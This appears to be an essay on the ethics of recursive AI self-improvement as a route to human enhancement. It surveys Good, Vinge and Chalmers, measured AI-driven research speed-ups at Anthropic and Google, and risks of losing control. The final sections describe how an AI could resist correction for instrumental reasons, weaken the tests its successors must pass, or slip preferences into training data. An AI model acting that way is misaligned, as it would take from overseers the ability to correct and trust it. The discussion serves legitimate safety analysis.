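# The Ethics of Self-Improving AI and Its Use to Speed Up Human Enhancement

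## What self-improving AI and human enhancement are, and how they came to be linked

Recursive self-improvement is when artificial intelligence (AI) designs better AI, which in turn designs better AI. Human enhancement means raising a person's abilities above their healthy level, as opposed to treating illness. Since about 1960, engineers, mathematicians and philosophers have discussed machines that improve themselves and people who think better with the help of machines, often as two separate ways to produce minds more capable than any that exist now. Some people want to speed up human enhancement by letting AI improve itself as fast as it can, because very capable AI might work out how to raise human intelligence, health and lifespan far sooner than human researchers would.

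### AI that improves AI

A recursive procedure takes its own output as its next input. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explained the idea using ancestry in an October 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* To trace someone's ancestors, you ask who their parents are, then who those people's parents are, and so on. With self-improving AI, the pattern runs forward, so a current AI builds a better one, its "child", which then builds a child of its own. Zittrain added that somebody or something has to judge what counts as better. If each new system also refines that judgement, the descendants a few generations on could be quite unlike the original system.

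The process is *partial* while people still do some of the steps, and *full* when they do none. The AI company Anthropic uses the term for the full form, a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The companies' current process is partial, because AI writes much of their code but people still direct and check the work. Full automation removes the delays that human steps cause, but also the chance for people to notice something wrong at those steps and stop.

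*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was not superintelligent because it was superhuman only at chess. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggested a standard for "greatly": the AI should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

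*Alignment* is the fit between what an AI system pursues and what people intend or value, and *misalignment* is the lack of that fit. A misaligned system need not be hostile. Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run if a very powerful system valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system whose actions affect them. Either problem can occur without the other, since people might be unable to correct an aligned system but still able to switch off a misaligned one. Most catastrophic cases combine misalignment with loss of control.

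### Enhancement, treatment and tools

Alexandre Erler and Vincent Müller, two philosophers of technology, count an intervention as an enhancement if it improves someone's functioning beyond what is normal or gives that person a capability that other people lack. Some treatments also fit this definition. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) give the example of the COVID-19 vaccines, which protect health by conferring an immunity that people don't normally have. They make a similar point about brain–computer interfaces, devices that carry signals from the brain to a computer or from a computer to the brain. A paralysed patient with such a device may regain the ordinary ability to use a tablet, but does so by controlling it with thought, which people normally can't do. Erler and Müller call such cases "therapeutic enhancements" and deny that the line between treatment and enhancement is strict.

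Longer life is even harder to classify as medicine or enhancement. A drug that kept people of eighty as fit as people of fifty would prevent much illness, but it would also make them healthier than is normal at their age. A supporter of faster AI can therefore describe much the same research as either medicine or enhancement, and a claim that its benefits are beyond dispute may depend on which description is used.

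*Cognitive enhancement* improves memory, attention, reasoning or learning by changing a person's brain or genes. A *cognitive aid* is an outside tool, such as a chatbot, that helps a person think without changing the brain directly. A calculator, for example, gives the right product without making its user better at multiplication. Erler and Müller use a wider term, "intellectual augmentation", for both. The two can be similar, as in their example of two headsets that augment attention. One stimulates the brain so that the wearer concentrates better, while the other, which is closer to an aid, only sounds an alert when the wearer's attention drifts.

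Some philosophers reject this distinction as well. Chalmers himself, with Andy Clark, proposed in 1998 that a mind can extend into the tools a person thinks with, and on that view a good enough aid becomes part of the thinker. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a person can lose an aid or a company can withdraw it. What the person can do afterwards depends on what happened to their own abilities while they were using it.

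### Two loops, and how they met

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to raise human ability with computers without changing the brain, using what would now be called a cognitive aid. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) treated the person at work as one system made up of a human being, a language, physical tools, methods, and the training to use them. He doubted that native intelligence was what held people back, and looked for gains in the rest of the system. In his example, an architect designs a building on a screen while a computer, the "clerk", redraws the hillside and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" for this, provided it did not imply an attempt to increase native intelligence.

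He also wanted the researchers to use their results to improve their own work. He recommended helping computer programmers first, partly because the researchers needed to program. Four to six of them would build tools for the programming their research required, then use those tools to build the next ones. Engelbart called this the "regenerative" feature of the plan. It was a self-improvement loop that involved people in every cycle.

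In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better machine. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. How to give machines such an aim is now called the alignment problem, and Good did not explain how to solve it.

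Three years later, Good (1962) set out the steps. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, Good expected work on problems such as those of medicine to "make giant strides every month", while human scientists might have to accept a lesser role. This plan, published in the same year as Engelbart's report, is an early form of the present proposal, in which machines design better machines and people benefit from the resulting medical advances.

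Good made his best-known statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

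Chalmers ends his quotation of this passage just before the condition. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted it in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but thought Good had not faced its implications. Vinge objected that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge's essay matters here mainly because it described paths to superhuman intelligence other than computers that "wake up". He listed large networks together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users would count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the approach that works through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and he thought it was very likely easier than AI alone, since evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. His suggested projects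 ranged from letting human–computer teams into chess tournaments to giving the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. Vinge's term covered both outside tools and changes to the brain, while Engelbart had used nearly the same words for tools alone.

Vinge had hoped that this path would be clearly safer, but he admitted that he could not show it. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge himself worried that people have evolved over millions of years to be ready to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an amplified human one. His worry challenges the view that enhanced people are the safe alternative to AI.

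Vinge saw amplified humans as a possible route to superhuman intelligence. Chalmers also considered enhancement coming first, as well as the reverse order, in which AI comes first and enhancement follows.

Chalmers began by putting Good's reasoning into steps. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that superintelligence. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents people or machines from using their capacities. The last step also depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the one before, capability after 49 generations is more than a hundred times its starting level. If the gains instead halve each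 time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability levels off about 21 percent above its starting level. Chalmers gave this pattern of halving gains as an example of how the thesis might fail.

Chalmers observed that self-improving AI amplifies the ability to design AI, and that other abilities grow with it only to the extent that they correlate with it. He found this more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, though he noted that the link can be indirect, since a good designer need not be happy to create happy systems. Similarly, the argument for an intelligence explosion does not establish whether skill at building AI carries over into skill at improving human brains.

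Chalmers saw four options for people once superintelligent systems exist: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means living apart from these systems, perhaps with one side in a virtual world. He expected many people to find that unattractive, much as they would a society that shuts out progress elsewhere. Inferiority means sharing a world with the systems as lesser beings, which he thought might be unworkable and would threaten the significance of human lives. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by undergoing whole brain emulation and then enhancing the copy. A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer copy of a particular brain that would think as the original does.

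Chalmers wrote that this might happen on the way to superhuman AI, or later, perhaps because people had designed the AI to value their enhancement. This connects the two loops, because enhancement becomes something that AI does for people as well as their way of not being left behind. It would also be more drastic than a better memory. Chalmers thought that matching the speed of machines in the long run would probably mean giving up the biological brain altogether. The entrepreneurs who now talk of merging people with AI have rarely been so explicit about what people would have to give up.

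### The argument in five premises

Chalmers had good reason to set out speculative reasoning as premises and a conclusion, because opponents can then see exactly what they have to deny and what follows if they deny it. The case for speeding up self-improving AI for the sake of human enhancement can be set out in the same form, as follows.

1. AI that improves itself would soon become far more capable.
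2. People could keep it under control.
3. It would greatly speed up human enhancement.
4. The gain outweighs the risk, and no safer route offers it.
5. Those who would build it are entitled to decide, and the benefits would be fairly shared.

Conclusion: developers should press on towards full recursive self-improvement.

If any of the five premises is false, the argument fails, and the promise of enhancement does not justify the conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, since someone might reach it from other premises, such as ones about military rivalry. All five premises are also less likely to be true together than any one is alone. A reader who gave each an 80 percent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all five together only about a 33 percent chance. The premises are not independent, however, because better control reduces the risk weighed in premise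 4, and faster enhancement increases the gain weighed against it.

Critics dispute different premises, and their objections are not always compatible. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the predicted leap in machine intelligence depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Vinge accepted that the leap would happen but denied that people could control it. He thought it impractical to confine a mind that runs far faster than its keepers. He also expected that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. If Thorstad is right, there is much less reason to fear the outcome Vinge described, but also much less reason to hope that AI will speed up human enhancement.

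A critic can also accept both the leap and the control but doubt that a superb software designer could speed up a drug trial that needs years of observing patients. Those who would rather enhance people first, by slower means, dispute premise 4's claim that no safer route exists. Supporters of the premise can cite Zittrain's point in the Harvard Gazette interview that cheap superintelligence would offer advances that people would find hard to refuse and that some would call immoral to refuse.

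Someone who accepts every earlier premise can still dispute premise 5. The remark about a sinister elite was a complaint about who gets the benefits, and it would apply even if the technology worked perfectly. A company could also be right about the capability, the control, the medical results and the balance of risk, and still have no authority to take that risk on behalf of everyone else.

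## How AI is used to build better AI, and how fast the process now runs

The first of the five premises is that AI which improves itself would soon become far more capable. Some of this self-improvement is already happening. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three companies that build the most capable models, use AI at nearly every step of making their next models. It is hard to measure how much faster this makes them, and how far the speed-up could go depends on a number that nobody knows well.

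### One cycle of research

A cycle begins when researchers pick a question, such as whether filtering the training text differently would produce a better model. They write code to test the idea, run the experiment on a small model, and judge whether the gain is real and would hold in a full-size model. Engineers then combine the ideas that worked and train the next large model, which occupies many chips. Researchers use that model in the next cycle.

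People still choose most of the goals. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that engineers give Claude, the company's model, a goal but no longer need to give it a method. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that someone has specified, but it is much weaker at choosing what to aim for.

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Claude writes code faster than people can read it, so review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, also Claude, that reads each proposed change. The company ran the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

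Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own, are good at some parts of running experiments and poor at others. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents succeeded alone 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

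Humans do most of the judging of results, but AI does some of it. Anthropic tracks how often Claude gets through a coding session without correction, and another instance of Claude decides which sessions count as successes. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Zittrain remarked that somebody or something has to judge what counts as better. The choice of judge matters here because one with the same blind spots as the model it evaluates could miss the same failures.

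The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. People still decide what goes into a training run and work out what went wrong when it fails.

### Better code, better data and better teamwork

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list recursive improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The other three are larger scale, new kinds of AI and large collectives of agents. Recursive improvement can come through code and design, data, or cooperation among agents.

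AI improves code and design by rewriting training software so that the same chips do more, or by finding a better structure for the model. Anthropic runs a small test of this skill on each new Claude model, giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was and does not represent a speed-up of real training. Comparing models on the same task is more informative.

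Data is a less obvious route, but companies have used it for longer. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a model gathers or generates training data, selects the best of it, learns from it, and refines its answers, while an automatic evaluation runs alongside. One system covered in the paper, Craw4LLM, uses a model to decide which web pages to collect. It visited 21 percent of the pages but kept over 95 percent of the performance that an ideal selection would have given. A model can also write problems, attempt them, and learn from the attempts that pass a check, though the quality of the check limits how well the model learns.

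The clearest example of cooperation is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. A group of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open question in alignment research. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. Anthropic scored the work by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing.

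However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. The second limitation affects the whole loop, because a method that works on a small model helps build the next generation only if it also works on a large one, and testing that requires a large, expensive experiment.

### When gains speed up and when they slow down

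AI progress depends on hardware as well as software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on chips 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Multiplied together, these increase *effective compute* about elevenfold a year, which the researchers round down to tenfold. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a leap within months would have to come mainly from software. The usual growth model therefore holds the stock of chips fixed and assumes that AI does all the research.

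The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles once. Doubling the software's efficiency therefore requires multiplying total effort by 2^(1/r). At r = 1.5 that is about 1.59, so each doubling takes 1.59 times as much new effort as the one before. But software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

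If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go as follows.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Ten doublings in all (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6 months | about 4.4 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months | about 53 years |

At r = 1.5 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 58 months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. No physical system can complete it, so the model must fail by then. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to bend any such curve into an S-shape well before that, but they regard the point at which it bends as unknown. At r = 0.7 the software keeps improving without limit, but more and more slowly. Even that is faster than Chalmers's example of gains that halve each time,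 where capability levels off.

The same arithmetic shows why full automation would matter. If a fixed group of people did the research, effort would accumulate at a constant rate, and each doubling would take 2^(1/r) times as long as the last. That factor is above 1 for any positive r, so progress would slow down unless the companies kept hiring. Progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if the AI systems being improved also do the research.

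Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), took 1.2 as their central value and 0.4 to 3.6 as the plausible range. With a first doubling of 12 months, r = 1.2 would bring the idealised total to about 110 months. At r = 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before, and there would be no explosion. The range is so wide partly because companies added researchers and chips in the same years, which makes it hard to tell which of them produced the past progress.

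That problem also affects the model, which treats research as pure thought. Researchers have to run experiments, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thought can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, the two were substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion without more chips. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, more of one was of little use without more of the other. More efficient software reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but it helps less with ideas that can be shown to work only at full scale.

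More generally, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work in a research cycle keeps its old speed, the cycle can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Anthropic's queue for code review is a small example.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* brings several of these doubts together. He argues that it is extraordinary to claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude, and he thinks supporters have not offered the strong evidence such a claim needs. He then gives reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas become harder to find because researchers pick the easy ones first. A single slow step can hold up all the others, and physical resources run short. Ability also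 does not always rise in proportion to the resources invested. Chess programs, for example, have gained rating points at a roughly steady pace while their computing power grew exponentially.

Defenders of the growth model reply that r already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, as happened with computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density every two years, the trend known as Moore's law, took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But over those four decades density doubled about twenty times while the research workforce doubled only about four times, so r was somewhere near 5. If chips had been able to design chips, progress would have accelerated even as ideas became harder to find. Software may behave differently, and chip research also required increasingly expensive factories.

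The objection about slow steps is harder to answer in the abstract. Favaro and Clark argue that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from incremental work in which engineers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this kind of work. If they are right, a lack of original ideas would hold AI back less than many people expect, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

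Steady gains in rating were enough to take chess programs from losing to Kasparov to beating every human player. I think Thorstad's case against the present proposal is weakest on this point.

 His arguments tell strongly against growth without end, but premise 1 needs only a burst that lasts for several doublings.

### What the companies have measured

According to the most quoted figure, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

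Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much producing eight times as much code would raise research output overall (METR, 2026). Kwa assumed that the new code is as good as the old. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, then under the Cobb–Douglas formula, which economists use when one input can partly replace another, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree. One reader objected that the rest of the job may be a strict bottleneck. In that case, even if code took no time to write, a researcher's output could at most double, and much of the extra code would add nothing.

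Staff estimates are higher but less reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a May 2026 survey, METR separated gains in speed from gains in value, because people who have AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that were not worth doing before. A likely example is Anthropic's report that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. No company would have assigned an engineer to those fixes for that long, so the work was useful but did not move research forward by four years.

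Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement, the step where people still lead. It collected 129 moments from real sessions where a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

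Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these figures do not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, when the person's choice was strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. A model that merely tended to disagree with people would show the same pattern. The rise from one model to the next is better evidence, since all the models were tested on the same cases.

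By September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research tasks. Claude's share of the research progress may not be as large, because people tend to hand over the tasks AI already does well. Benjamin Todd, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This would require the remaining tasks to be about as easy to hand over as the earlier ones.

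### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and studied data on unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

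The public part of the argument uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. In the findings Mowshowitz quotes, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the rest of its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

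The result depends a good deal on the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI training works best, so it may overstate progress on other tasks.

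METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. By October, staff who answered informal polls believed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. If individuals do work 12 times as fast while the models improve only twice as fast, most of the individual gain does not carry over to model improvement, as one would expect from Amdahl's law.

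METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the redacted details could show other developers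 how to go faster.

### Google DeepMind's finding, and why the results differ

Google DeepMind seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report for a model released in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). Google surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked an index of 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the production code, but people still had to correct about 88 percent of code changes. The share of changes that people handed entirely to agents grew from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September.

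In late November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He also said that Google would keep people in charge of the process, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

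Part of the disagreement is about the word "significant". Google's index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, about 30 percent faster. Google could not rule out chance, but half a year of data may be too little to detect a real change of that size. A factor of 1.3 is also the low end of what METR considered plausible for Anthropic, so the two results are closer than they seem from their headlines.

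There may also be real differences between the companies. Google's Argon model scored above the earlier trend, which Google credited to more investment and computing power. In Anthropic's case, METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR's data also included unreleased Anthropic models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Kavukcuoglu spoke after Google had released further models, which he was promoting at the time. In *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic version of the same interview, Stephen Morris also quotes him crediting investments that the lab had chosen six or seven months earlier. His remark and his company's report can both be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, as Thorstad expects, AI could do a growing share of that work while the pace of progress, which would have slowed without AI,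 stays the same.

None of these measurements gives a value for r, because the growth model assumes a fixed number of chips and no human involvement, while the companies are still buying chips and people still take part in every cycle. A single doubling of the pace, like the one METR found at Anthropic, could occur with r above or below 1. A pace that kept rising after the number of chips stopped growing would be stronger evidence for premise 1.

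## How people could lose control of AI that designs its successors

The second premise is that people could keep self-improving AI under control. Alignment researchers still have no method they trust for controlling systems more capable than they are. People could lose control if small errors build up from one model to the next, if developers approve work they no longer understand, or if a model acts to stop people from changing it. A company that no longer understands its models' work is also less likely to notice that a flaw has spread or that a model is resisting correction.

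### Flaws that pass from one generation to the next

A model can pass a flaw to its successor through the training code it writes, the data it produces or the answers it scores. Suppose a model tends to score confident answers above correct ones. If developers use it to score its successor's practice answers, the successor learns to sound confident. When the successor scores the next model's answers, it passes on the same bias, perhaps in a stronger form.

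New flaws can also appear when developers copy everything correctly. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by the law professor Peter Salib (2024), describes an AI that researchers trained in a virtual world to open locked chests. Each chest took one key, and there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys, although half of them were now useless and only opening chests had ever earned a reward. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns to pursue something that was only correlated with what its training rewarded. An AI that trains a successor has the same problem, because the successor can end up with different aims even if it is trained with an exact copy of the AI's own scoring rule.

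A long chain of successors is likely to keep its intended aims only if each step is very reliable. Let p be the chance that a generation keeps the aims, given that the one before it had them. If p is the same for every generation and lost aims never return, the chance that the aims survive n generations is pⁿ. Over 20 generations, p = 0.99 gives about 82 percent and p = 0.95 gives about 36 percent. A 90 percent chance over 20 generations would require p of about 0.995. Nobody can measure p that precisely, because there have been far too few generations of models to count the failures. Faster research also fits more generations into each year, which gives the aims more chances to be lost.

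The formula leaves out repair. Suppose p is 0.95, but developers correct a flawed generation's aims half the time when they train the next one. The chance that a generation has the intended aims then settles at about 91 percent, however long the chain gets. Developers already do roughly this when they find unwanted behaviour in one model and change the training of the next. But repair works only if someone can still recognise the flaw and the flawed model has not already done permanent damage.

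Errors could also compound. Each model might be slightly harder to understand than the last, or worse at checking its successor. If the chance of losing the aims is 1 percent in the first generation, 2 percent in the second and so on up to 20 percent, the aims survive all 20 generations only about 10 percent of the time. The first generation is just as reliable as in the 82 percent case, so early success would give little warning.

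A run of well-behaved models is still some evidence that the next will behave well, especially if developers trained them all in a similar way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its current ones have no severe hidden misalignment. It also lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, a limitation that matters more for self-improving AI.

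### When people approve work they cannot check

Anthropic's code review queue is partly due to a shortage of time, which more reviewers could relieve. But adding reviewers does not help if none of them can tell good work from bad. Yang and colleagues note that as models approach human ability in a field, human feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve them. Their claim is about capability, but people who cannot judge which of two answers is better may also be unable to judge which is safer.

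In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) compares the problem to a bail hearing. A judge deciding whether to release someone whom an opaque AI system has labelled "high-risk" might never overrule the label. If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system on a familiar question, Conitzer argues, people would find it very hard to object when a superhuman AI vouches for an even more capable one. Self-improvement could therefore still be classed as partial because a person approves every step, long after that approval has stopped being much of a check.

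*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear standard of success. Checking whether new code trains a model faster is not fuzzy, because researchers can time it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Deciding whether an honesty test on a small model tells us anything about a much larger one is fuzzy, and experts may agree on the wrong answer.

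Science has often recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake did little harm in the decades it lasted. In alignment research, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the release of a dangerous system might be what exposes such a mistake. Capability researchers can more easily find their mistakes, because they can train a model, test it and try again. AI is therefore likely to speed up capability research more than alignment research.

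Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "capability–control gap" between what AI can do and what people and institutions can monitor and stop. They warn against judging the danger only by whether the gap is growing. Safeguards may have enough margin to cope with a growing gap, while a gap that has stayed the same for years may already be unsafe.

### Reasons and means to resist correction

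A system can have reason to resist correction without any survival instinct. A machine that makes paper clips will stop making them if someone switches it off or retrains it to make staples, so a system that plans ahead and pursues paper clips has reason to prevent both. More money, computing power and freedom of action would also help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

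Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the argument does not show that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention, since much depends on how the system works and on its constraints. A model that plans only to the end of a short task has little reason to act on what might happen to it next week, and neither does a model whose aims include accepting correction. But developers are trying to build AI that can run research projects for months, and interruptions matter more to a system that plans that far ahead.

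An AI that does AI research would have some of the means to escape human control, because the work requires access to training code, chips, data and the tests that new models must pass. It could use that access to weaken a test or put its own preferences into the training data, without having to break into any system. Developers usually fix a bad model by training a better one, but this might not work if the suspect model does the training.

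People could lose control of AI even if it never resisted them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slow route in which institutions delegate more and more decisions until people can't realistically take them back. A laboratory where nobody can train a model without AI would be in this position, even if its AI obeyed every instruction. People hoping for medical advances may find this kind of loss the easiest to overlook, because life could keep getting better while it happened.

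### Three levels of danger

People who discuss the safety of self-improving AI often have different outcomes in mind. In October 2026, at an event organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person dropped out because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, from reducing weaknesses in computer security to gaining a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for the world. Another condition, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was that the AI should not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

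He thinks the conditions differed so much because the participants were picturing different results. The process might fizzle out, but if it takes off, he distinguishes three levels:

1. *Stronger digital AI.* The AI hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily than today's models, but affects the physical world only through the kinds of connection that already exist.
2. *AI that acts in the physical world.* It runs factories and robots and perhaps builds more of them, but people can still follow its reasoning.
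3. *AI beyond human concepts.* It understands the world in a way that people can't grasp, so they see things change without knowing what is happening.

At the third level, the AI might even want to know what people think of its decisions, but people couldn't give a useful answer. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk, but that doesn't help the family choose a country.

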